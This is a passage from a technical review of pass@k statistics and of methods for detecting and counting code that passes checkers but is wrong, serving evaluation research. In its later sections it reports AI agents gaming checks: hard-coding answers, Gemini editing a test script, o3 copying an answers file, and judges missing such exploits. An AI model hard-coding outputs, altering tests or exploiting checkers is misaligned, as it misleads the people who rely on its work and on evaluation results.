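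This interval is too wide for a claim about the benchmark alone, so the analyst has to estimate v on each task. Exact formulas for v, such as the one in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), depend on the unknown s. Substituting c/n for s makes the estimated v zero for every task without a pass, so the result is unreliable on benchmarks with many hard tasks.

The bootstrap does the same job as the standard error by simulation:

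1. Draw M tasks at random from the benchmark with replacement, keeping all attempts at each task together.
2. Average the pass@k estimates of the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

*CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, resamples its tasks 20,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in pass@3. Each resample includes all three models' results on the drawn tasks, so the differences between models are paired. Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. If the per-task scores of two models have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

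Resampling the attempts within each task as well reintroduces the bias of the plug-in estimate, because the resampled data come from a generator whose pass rate is exactly c/n.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula gives nearly the same answer. Neither method is reliable with few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, each scored right or wrong. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on that approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well at every size. On real benchmarks with 15 or 20 questions, some normal intervals had zero width and others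 extended below 0% or above 100%.

The Wilson interval requires scores of 0 or 1, so it suits pass@k across tasks only when n equals k; with more attempts, per-task scores can be fractions. Bowyer and colleagues write that they don't know how best to build a conventional interval for a benchmark's pass@k, and suggest a Bayesian model in which the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution. The lack of a conventional interval matters for a benchmark of 30 tasks, but with many hundreds of independent tasks Miller's formula applies, because the unbiased estimate is an ordinary average over tasks.

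Treating related tasks as independent can distort the error estimate far more than the normal approximation does. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. The standard deviation of a pass@1 score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an interval that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

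Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to 85%. It can't do better with so few, and with 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single repository the same method had a coverage of zero, because there was nothing else to draw. Qiu gets around this by estimating ρ, the correlation between problems from the same source, on earlier data. With V problems per source, the interval widens by a factor of

√[1 + (V − 1)ρ]

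For ten variants of each template and ρ = 0.74, the factor is 2.8. On the GSM-Symbolic samples with few templates, applying this correction restored coverage for pass@1 to 93–98%. For pass@16, coverage reached only 85% with twenty templates and 76% with ten, so a correction tested on pass@1 may not carry over to larger k.

Grouping tasks can also change a conclusion. In one comparison in *CUA-SWE*, two models differ by 16.7 points in pass@3. The interval is 2.8 to 30.6 when the unit is a single task, but −6.7 to 42.9 when the unit is a family of related tasks, so the lead could be due to chance. The same change barely affects a 31-point difference in another comparison.

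### What a worst-case margin covers

Some papers report the largest error that the attempts could cause. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* studies diffusion language models, which can fill in a text in any order instead of from left to right. It finds the success rate at which the unbiased pass@k estimate has the highest variance, assumes that every task has this rate, and works out the 95% margin in percentage points:

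| Benchmark | Tasks | k = 32, n = 128 | k = 16, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±1.9 | ±2.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±3.4 | ±5.0 |
| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 30 | ±7.9 | not given |

The paper's advice to make two to four times k attempts follows from these figures. The estimate for a task is most uncertain when the task's success rate is near 1/(2k), where the standard deviation is roughly 0.43 √(k/n). The worst-case uncertainty therefore depends on the ratio of n to k and, when estimates are averaged across tasks, on the number of tasks.

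The paper concludes that this is enough to separate its results from sampling noise. That is reasonable for MBPP but not for AIME, a set of 30 competition maths problems. On AIME 2024, the new method has a pass@k of 0.344 and the best older method has 0.323, a gap well inside the margin. The true margin is probably smaller, since few problems have the success rate that would make it largest, but the bound can't establish a two-point difference. The margins also treat the tasks as fixed. As an estimate for competition problems in general, a score of 0.344 on 30 problems could be off by up to 17 points.

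A worst-case margin for an average is of little use when exploits are rare. Suppose every HumanEval task has an exploit rate of w = 0.0001 and an analyst makes 128 attempts at each. The true average wrong@32 is 0.32%, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.22 points, which is far smaller than the worst-case margin of 3.4 points but about 70% of the quantity itself. The analyst should expect 2.1 exploits in 20,992 attempts, and about one such evaluation in eight would find none. In a search of 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one exploit on any given task is 63%. A result of "0 ± 3.4 points" at k = 32 is therefore compatible both with that search being safe and with it finding exploits on most tasks.

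Averaging also hides exploits that are concentrated in a few checkers. If one checker out of 164 were so weak that every attempt exploited it, the average would rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Should a success rate replace pass@k?

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k is too noisy for ranking models and proposes the per-attempt success rate with a Bayesian interval instead. The method assumes that each attempt at a task falls into one of several categories, such as correct, partly correct or badly formatted, with unknown probabilities. It starts from a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every combination of probabilities as equally likely, and updates it with the observed counts. The score is a weighted average over categories and tasks.

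With only pass and fail, a task's success rate has the distribution Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1) after n attempts. Its mean is m = (c + 1)/(n + 2) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3). The benchmark score μ is the average of m over the M tasks, and its uncertainty is

σ² = (1/M²) Σ m(1 − m)/(n + 3)

With many tasks, μ ± 1.96σ is approximately a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true average with 95% probability given the prior and the data. It can be computed without simulation. Under this prior, μ is the ordinary average pulled towards one half by the same rule for every model, so it ranks models exactly as plain pass@1 does. Plain pass@1 therefore shares any advantage μ has in ranking, and the Bayesian method adds the interval.

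Hariri and colleagues tested the stability of rankings on eleven simulated models with known success rates, and on real models with 80 attempts per problem from four maths competitions. They counted the attempts needed for a ranking to match the final one and stop changing. With eleven real models, ranking by average success rate took 44 attempts on one competition and 27 on another, while ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average success rate didn't always settle within 80 attempts. Models with similar success rates take many attempts to rank reliably with any method. Two simulated models with true rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions were ranked correctly 84% of the time after 80 attempts, and reaching 95% took about 200.

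These results are weaker evidence against pass@k than they seem, because every method was judged by how well it matched the pass@1 ranking after 80 attempts. If two models change places as k grows, even a perfectly precise pass@8 would count as a failure. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* reports such a reversal between two ways of running the model LLaDA on MATH500. In one attempt, LLaDA solves 34.9% of problems with its default method and 25.1% when it fills in words in random order. With the larger number of attempts used for pass@k, random order leads by 63.0% to 46.5%. Someone who has a good checker and can make many attempts would do better with random order, but a ranking by pass@1 would put the default method first.

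A per-attempt rate is the right measure when there is only one try. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues this for computer-use agents, where a user can't keep the best of k runs. It adds that on an unchanging benchmark, pass@k equals the expected score of an agent that stores one successful run and replays it blindly. For code with an automatic checker, searching through many attempts is normal, and pass@k measures how often that search succeeds.

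Milletarì and Kundu showed that the variance of pass@k can be computed with exact sums, though Hariri and colleagues also object that it has no closed form. The Bayesian model can supply an interval by drawing success rates from each task's Beta distribution, converting them with 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging over tasks. Hariri and colleagues' complaint about high variance is fair when k is close to n.

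The proposed interval holds the tasks fixed, so its width approaches zero as attempts increase, even with only 30 problems. It is also too high for rare events, because the uniform prior applies to each task separately. Suppose an analyst makes 20 attempts at each of 164 tasks and finds no exploits. Each task then gets an estimated exploit rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 3.9% to 5.2%, even if the generator's true rate is zero. This shift cancels out in a ranking because it affects every model alike, but it makes the interval useless for estimating a rare rate. A prior that pools information across tasks would reduce the problem.

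Even a precise estimate of the average w isn't enough to determine the risk of a large search, because the risk also depends on how w varies across tasks. If w is 0.001 on each of 164 tasks, the average wrong@1,000 is 63%. If one task has w = 0.164 and the others have w = 0, the average w is the same, but the average wrong@1,000 is 0.6%.

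## How are passing but wrong programs recognised and counted?

A more detailed record doesn't help detect wrong answers that pass the checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. They imagine an observer who sees everything the training run produces, including the sampled answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's parameters. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong, with the same checker in both. The rewards depend only on the verdicts, so training proceeds in the same way and the records have the same distribution. An alarm based on the record alone therefore goes off equally often in both cases. Even if the observer knows that some accepted answers are wrong,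 the record doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted answer and any rule for labelling it correct or wrong, some possibility consistent with the record makes the rule wrong at least half the time.

The record includes the programs, so a reader can see that one returning an empty list doesn't sort, but only by knowing what sorting means, which the verdicts don't contain. The proofs allow for every way of labelling the accepted answers as right or wrong, and this outside knowledge rules some of them out. Counting wrong programs therefore takes a second judge that uses information about the intended behaviour that the checker doesn't use. The judge can be a larger test suite, a reference program, a fuller specification, a language model or a person.

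Moya and colleagues also assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, but real test suites sometimes reject correct ones. In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported that 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite had unstable tests, which could give different results on repeated runs of the same program and sometimes rejected the official fix. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct, partly because some problems allow several answers. False rejections lower a and so raise the wrong share. Unstable tests can also let wrong programs through. If a test passes a faulty program once in 100 runs, about ten of every 1,000 faulty programs generated will be accepted.

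### Larger and hidden test suites

The simplest way to recognise passing but wrong programs is to run them on a bigger test suite. HumanEval+ (2023) has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval for the same 164 tasks. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used both suites to test programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and that a compiler translated into Python. Of 1,640 attempts, 1,519 passed the original tests and 1,270 passed the larger suite, so the extra tests rejected 249 programs, or 16% of those that had passed. At least one of the ten attempts per task passed the original tests on 97.0% of tasks and the larger suite on 84.8%, so on about 20 tasks every program that passed the original tests was wrong. Some of the failures may come from the translation into Python, so the figures may not hold for models that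 write Python directly.

If the generator can read the tests, as coding agents often can, it can write a program that works only for those tests. Held-out tests, which the generator never sees, are meant to catch this. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files they could read and edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model) passed the visible tests 70 times. Six of those solutions failed a held-out test. Another three passed every test but relied on shortcuts that don't work for all valid inputs. The held-out tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

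SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so it leaves out many existing tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran the projects' other tests on patches that three tools produced for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human reviewers had screened for quality. Of 877 accepted patches, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the developers' own fix did not.

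### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

Wang and colleagues then looked for wrong patches that even the full set of tests might miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the generated patch and the developers' fix and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps only tests that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

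One of the issues concerned SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The generated patch stopped the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, and SWE-bench accepted it. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, and only the developers' fix raised the error.

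PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 accepted patches. Issue descriptions leave many details open, so a patch can behave differently without being wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, they couldn't tell what the right behaviour was.

Wang and colleagues report a wrong share of 11.0%, which is in line with these counts. If 22/77 of the 260 patches are wrong, there are about 74 wrong patches in that group. Another 23 patches outside the group failed the developers' full tests. The total is 97 of 877, or about 11%. They calculate that wrong patches inflate the three tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 6.2).

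The 51 undecided patches add more uncertainty than the small sample does. With 22 wrong out of 77, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 14% for the wrong share. But the estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and the share would be 31% if all of them were wrong. Examining more patches wouldn't narrow the range left by the undecided ones, because their issue descriptions don't settle what the program should do.

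Accepted programs can also be compared with each other when there is no reference program. If two of them give different outputs for a valid input that has only one right answer, at least one is wrong. Such inputs are hard to find. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose among 64 candidate programs per problem by running them and voting on their outputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to better choices than 64 random inputs. They therefore trained a model to search for inputs on which two given programs differ. Agreement between accepted programs is only weak evidence that they are correct, because they may all share a mistake.

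### Tests written to break wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests in two stages. In the first, a language model wrote tests for code affected by the developers' fix, including lines that no test had reached. In the second, a model wrote deliberately faulty variants of the fix, and three models voted on whether each variant behaved differently from it. The system added a test to reject each faulty variant that passed, and loosened any test that rejected a variant the models had judged equivalent to the fix.

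The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost, an earlier system for generating extra tests, rejected 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The published share of programs that pass but are wrong therefore depends on the method used to check them as well as on the programs themselves.

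Stricter tests may also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 issues and found that in 53 of them the tests required details specific to the developers' own fix. They repaired those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 issues reduces the rejections to 1,683, so about a tenth of the issues account for 23% of the rejections even after the repairs. Some of the tests for those issues may still be too strict.

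Yu and colleagues also classified 100 rejected patches by type of error, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35), but they didn't set out to check whether each patch was wrong. In one of their examples, 25 patches fail because they don't convert a database password to text before passing it on. That is a mistake only if someone intended to allow passwords that aren't text.

### Programs that meet the wrong specification

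When the checker is a formal specification, a second program can expose a gap in it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if two programs satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. One method in its dataset calculates the number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 instead of 0.

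Silva and colleagues' tool finds such cases by altering the original program, keeping the versions that Dafny still verifies, and running them on many inputs. To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that the specification allows at most one output for each input. Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. In one group, 70% of the specifications that the benchmark had labelled strong were weak.

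These figures count specifications, so most of the verified programs may still be correct. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, because some tasks have several right answers. A specification that allows only one output for each input can still require the wrong one.

Deciding whether a program is wrong takes a fuller specification. For sorting, the specification would also require the output to be a permutation of the input. A program proved to meet it is correct. If the proof attempt fails, the program may still be correct, so to show that it is wrong, the judge needs an input on which it breaks the added requirement.

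Running a specification on outputs known to be wrong can show whether it is complete enough. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 1,006 Rust programming problems with specifications for the verifier Verus. Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but the wrong outputs exposed 60 that were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, with −1 for each if the number is absent, but its specification accepted −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues could convert only 85% of the specifications into executable form and reviewed the rest by hand. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check in Dafny, where tests exposed specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak, even though the programs verified.

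Vempaty and colleagues measured how often formally verified programs are wrong. In their pipeline, Claude Opus 4.7 reads an English description and writes a Dafny specification, a program and a proof, and a compiler translates the verified program into Rust. On a Rust version of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed. Inadequate specifications could cause these failures, but so could errors in the translation or the tests, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Because the model wrote each specification itself, the rates are also weak evidence about searches against a fixed specification written by experts.

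On the LeetCode problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification. In the other 781 cases, the program seemed to be right and its specification faulty or incomplete.

Specifications matter more now that proofs have become cheap. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues reported that the best of ten models could prove about 14% of VeriContest's programs on the first attempt. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 problems then in the collection, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. They first had to restate the specifications for the proof checker Lean, which could have made some easier to satisfy. To check for this, they ran 658 of the new versions on right and wrong outputs and had a model compare others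 with the originals. They found none that was weaker, though for 178 specifications the model reviewed only a sample.

### Attempts, accepted programs and tasks

Published rates of wrong programs have different denominators. The rate per attempt estimates the average w, and the rate per accepted program is the wrong share. A third rate is the proportion of tasks with at least one wrong accepted program.

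| Benchmark and judge | Per attempt | Per accepted program | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, larger suite | 15.2% | 16.4% | at least 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified, PatchDiff and manual review | 6.4% | 11.0% | not given |
| SWE-bench Verified, strengthened tests | 14.6% | 19.8% | 50.2% |
| MBPP in Rust, proved programs, hidden tests | 6.0% | 11.5% | not given |
| VeriContest LeetCode, proved programs, hidden tests | 3.3% | 14.8% | not given |

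Of the two sets of proved programs, the one for the LeetCode problems has the lower rate per attempt but the higher wrong share, because the verifier accepted far fewer attempts. The proportion of tasks affected depends on how many programs were tried. Half of the SWE-bench issues had at least one wrong accepted patch from 30 agents, and the proportion would have been lower with fewer agents.

Studies of exploits by AI agents often count runs that take a shortcut, even if the result is correct. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and flagged 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. In one flagged run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, came across a file containing the answers and copied them. The output was right, so the run counts towards the exploit rate but not towards w.

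In *EvilGenie*, some solutions with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, and Gemini once edited the test script although its program was correct. Neither is an accepted but wrong program. The study's rates also depend heavily on the tests. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on 1 of the 145 unambiguous problems but on 4 of the 9 problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

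### Auditing a random sample

Reviewing every accepted program by hand is often too expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate the wrong share. Suppose the checker accepts c of n attempts at a task, and an auditor examines m of the accepted programs and finds x wrong. Then

estimated wrong share = x/m

estimated w = (c/n) · (x/m)

For example, if the checker accepts 2,000 of 10,000 attempts and an auditor finds 6 wrong programs in a random sample of 100 accepted ones, the wrong share is about 6% and w is about 0.012. The 95% Wilson interval for the wrong share is 2.8% to 12.5%. Multiplying by the acceptance rate of 0.2 gives limits of 0.0056 and 0.025 for w. The acceptance rate is also uncertain, but only by about 4% of its value. The estimate of wrong@100 is then 0.70, with limits of 0.43 and 0.92. If the auditor had examined 400 programs and found 24 wrong, the interval for the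 wrong share would be 4.1% to 8.8%.

The sample must be random. The shortest programs, or the first ones accepted by a search that tries likely candidates first, may be wrong more or less often than the rest.

Sampling from all of a benchmark's accepted programs together gives most of the weight to easy tasks. Suppose the checker accepts 900 programs on one task, all correct, and ten on another, five of them wrong. A random sample of 50 from all 910 will contain, on average, about half a program from the second task. The overall wrong share of 0.5% describes the collection fairly, but it doesn't show that half the accepted programs on the second task are wrong. To estimate the average w, the auditor should sample within each task, calculate (c/n)(x/m) for each and average the results.

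An automatic judge can make the audit more efficient by dividing the accepted programs into F that it flags and U that it doesn't. The auditor samples both groups, usually taking a larger fraction of the flagged one, and adds up the estimates:

estimated number wrong = F · (x/m among flagged) + U · (x/m among unflagged)

Wang and colleagues' estimate has this form, except that they didn't sample the unflagged group. Apart from the 23 patches that failed the developers' tests, they counted all 594 unflagged patches as correct. If 5% of those were wrong, the overall wrong share would be 14.5% instead of 11%.

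### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags a wrong program with probability d and a correct one with probability f, the false alarm rate. If the true wrong share is q, the proportion of accepted programs that it flags is

r = qd + (1 − q)f

Solving for q gives the corrected estimate:

q = (r − f)/(d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect screening tests. The correction works well when wrong programs are common, but not when they are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 accepted programs are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of wrong programs and 2% of correct ones. It flags 9 wrong programs and about 200 correct ones, so the flagged share is 2.1%, about twenty times the true share of 0.1%, and 96% of the flags are false alarms.

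The formula recovers the true share of 0.1% when d and f are known exactly. In practice, f has to be estimated from a sample. If the judge flags 20 of 1,000 programs known to be correct, the 95% interval for f runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. With those limits, the formula puts the share of wrong programs between a value below zero and 0.9%. Estimating a share of 0.1% would require measuring f to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

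Thaman checked 50 flagged runs from the Reward Hacking Benchmark by hand and found 3 false alarms. The judge flagged an average of 6.5% of runs in the benchmark's standard environment, so if the checked runs were typical, about 0.4% of all runs there were false alarms. That makes little difference for the model with the highest rate, 13.9%. But the judge flagged only 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's runs, so at the same false alarm rate, about two thirds of those flags would be wrong and the true rate would be about 0.2%.

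Missed cases are harder to rule out. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits, but the 95% upper limit on the proportion of unflagged runs containing exploits is still 7%. Since more than nine in ten runs were unflagged, the true average exploit rate could be twice the measured one. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5, as a judge, made one false alarm and missed nothing on the unambiguous problems. However, they mainly reviewed solutions that some automatic method had flagged and assumed that most of the others were legitimate, so the number of misses is uncertain.

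Having a person review every flagged program removes the false alarms. In the example with 10,000 accepted programs, the reviewer would examine 209 and confirm that 9 are wrong. Estimating how many wrong programs were not flagged requires a random sample of the remaining 9,791, only one of which is wrong. A sample of 500 would probably miss it, and the upper limit on the overall share of wrong programs would then still be about 0.8%, eight times the true value.

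## Does the share of wrong programs grow with the number of attempts?

On a single task with independent attempts, the share of wrong programs does not grow. The first accepted program is wrong with probability w/s no matter how many attempts it takes to find one, even though wrong@k approaches 1 as k increases.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same limit by a different route. They study a sampler that keeps going until an imperfect checker accepts, which takes 1/s attempts on average, and compare it with the best possible sampler. If nothing limits how far the output may depart from the generator's usual behaviour, the loss in accuracy is

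(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s)

where p is the probability that an attempt is correct, and J is the fraction of correct programs that the checker accepts minus the fraction of wrong ones that it accepts. Writing out J reduces this expression to w/s.

Across a benchmark, the share of accepted programs that are wrong usually grows with the number of attempts, because the programs accepted late in a search come from different tasks than those accepted early.

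### Why late acceptances are more often wrong

Suppose a user makes up to k attempts at each of two tasks and submits the first program that passes the tests, if any does. On task A, half of all attempts are correct, and one in 200 is wrong but passes the tests (a = 0.5, w = 0.005). On task B, no attempt is correct, but one in 500 passes the tests (a = 0, w = 0.002).

| Attempts k | pass@k, task A | pass@k, task B | Average pass@k | Average chance of a correct submission | Wrong share of submissions |
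|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.002 | 0.254 | 0.250 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.509 | 0.495 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.181 | 0.591 | 0.495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 47% |

The share of wrong programs is constant on each task, at 1% on A and 100% on B. The overall share rises with the number of attempts because nearly all of A's submissions occur within the first ten attempts, while B's continue for hundreds more. Average pass@k rises from 0.51 at k = 10 to 0.93 at k = 1,000, and the entire gain comes from wrong programs.

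The change is sharper among programs that the checker accepts on one particular attempt. For attempt j, the expected wrong share is

Σ w(1 − s)^(j − 1) / Σ s(1 − s)^(j − 1)

with both sums running over the tasks. The factor (1 − s)^(j − 1) is the chance that a task is still unsolved when attempt j begins. In the example, a program first accepted on attempt 5 is wrong with probability 7%. On attempt 10 the figure is 69%, and on attempt 20 it is above 99.9%. A user who has seen nineteen rejections is almost certainly working on task B.

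### The ceiling on two code benchmarks

Stroebl and colleagues carried out the first full study of this effect in code. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the checker, and the larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which accepted programs were wrong. Each model made at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o. They mostly use "false positive rate" to mean the wrong share.

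The wrong share rose almost linearly as models got weaker. For a weak model, a is small on most tasks, so the few wrong programs that get through make up more of what the checker accepts. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy can't exceed the average of a/s over the tasks. For several models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks analyzed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. The link between weak models and wrong programs was even stronger on these tasks.

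The ceiling also depends on tasks for which the checker never accepted a program. For a substantial fraction of HumanEval+ tasks, the checker accepted none of the 1,000 programs that the model Command Light wrote for each task. Stroebl and colleagues bound the ceiling by assuming that any programs eventually accepted on such tasks would be either all correct or all wrong. The two-task example suggests that the true ceiling is nearer the pessimistic bound, since correct programs are rarest on these tasks.

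Their choice of tasks may also have lowered the measured wrong share. They left out 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the larger suite. The main cause was a fault in how that suite compared large numbers, but the same rule would remove any genuine task like B. Counting some debatable programs as wrong may have raised the share. Some of these were only slow on large inputs, and others raised an error on an empty list when the task didn't specify what to do with one. Another program was clearly wrong, because it was asked to return the positive numbers in a list and also converted them to integers.

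### When another attempt does more harm than good

Allowing more attempts never reduces the expected number of correct submissions, because a task that already has an accepted program keeps it. Whether the extra submissions are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty, and no submission a value of 0. They took 200 HumanEval attempts per task from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average score for each limit on the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was at most 5 attempts for all four models, even with no penalty for computation.

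The limit is so low because one more attempt is worthwhile only if the wrong share among the programs it adds is below 1/(1 + C), where C is the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit of a correct one. For C = 4, the threshold is 20%. In the two-task example, the wrong share is 12.5% on the sixth attempt and 21.8% on the seventh, so the user should stop after six.

The same rule applies to a simplified model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. On both kinds of task, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The wrong share is then 16% among programs accepted on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts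 are best. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is best not to use Llama at all. Because the tests are equally strict on easy and hard tasks, the rise in the wrong share comes entirely from the generator's lower success rate on later attempts.

The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The best limit on attempts was higher for the models with a gradual rise, especially when the assumed penalty for an error was small. The limit of 5 is therefore specific to these models, these tests and the assumed penalty.

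### Tasks with no correct program to find

Many real program repair tasks resemble Task B. For 45 of the 69 defects that Long and Rinard studied, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the largest number for any defect was four.

In the PHP interpreter, passing patches outnumbered correct ones by tens to one, compared with hundreds to one in the other programs. For three PHP defects, every passing patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's in the benchmark.

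Drawing more patches at random from a fixed search space leaves w/s unchanged, but enlarging the space adds new candidates, which changes both a and w. In this way, a larger search space could make the two repair systems find correct patches for fewer defects.

### An exact formula for mixed searches

Many searches combine attempts from several models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for the probability that the submitted program is correct when the user picks at random among the accepted ones. Suppose generator m makes n_m attempts, with probabilities a_m and s_m on the task. Then

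P(correct submission) = ∫ Σ n_m a_m (1 − s_m u)^(n_m − 1) Π (1 − s_l u)^(n_l) du, for u from 0 to 1

The sum runs over the generators m, and the product runs over all generators l other than m.

The formula follows from giving every program a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and submitting the accepted program that arrives first, which is the same as picking an accepted program at random. A correct program that arrives at time u is submitted if the checker accepts it and no other accepted program arrives earlier. Each other program has probability su of being both accepted and earlier, so it leaves the first program in place with probability 1 − su. Multiplying these probabilities, integrating over u and summing over the programs gives the formula. With one generator, it reduces to (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

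Mixing models can change the wrong share even on a single task. Suppose one model has a = 0.02 and w = 0.002, and another has a = 0.002 and w = 0.02. With 200 attempts from the first model, the submission is correct with probability 0.90. With 100 attempts from each, correct and wrong submissions each have probability 0.49.

The formula also shows how quickly a search reaches its ceiling. Let f be the checker's false positive rate on a task, the fraction of wrong programs that it accepts. The paper distinguishes two regimes:

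- If f is at least some f₀ above zero on every task, the gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially. With f₀ = 0.01 and a checker that accepts most correct programs, less than 1% of the ceiling is still missing after 500 attempts.
- If f can be arbitrarily close to zero on some tasks, the proof guarantees only a power law, so the number of correct submissions may keep growing for much longer.

In either case, a search with few attempts does almost as well as it would with a perfect checker, one that never accepts a wrong program. With n attempts, the imperfect checker lowers the chance of submitting a correct program by at most n times the average f. If f averages 0.001, the reduction is at most one percentage point for ten attempts, but for 1,000 attempts the bound is 100 percentage points and no longer rules anything out.

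### Do stronger models fool the tests less often?

The same paper reports a replication of the link between a model's accuracy and its errors, but it measures a different quantity from Stroebl and colleagues. This quantity is f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and it rises with model strength. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between f and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97, and across ten models on MBPP it was 0.95.

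Both results can hold at once. If the checker accepts every correct program, the wrong share is

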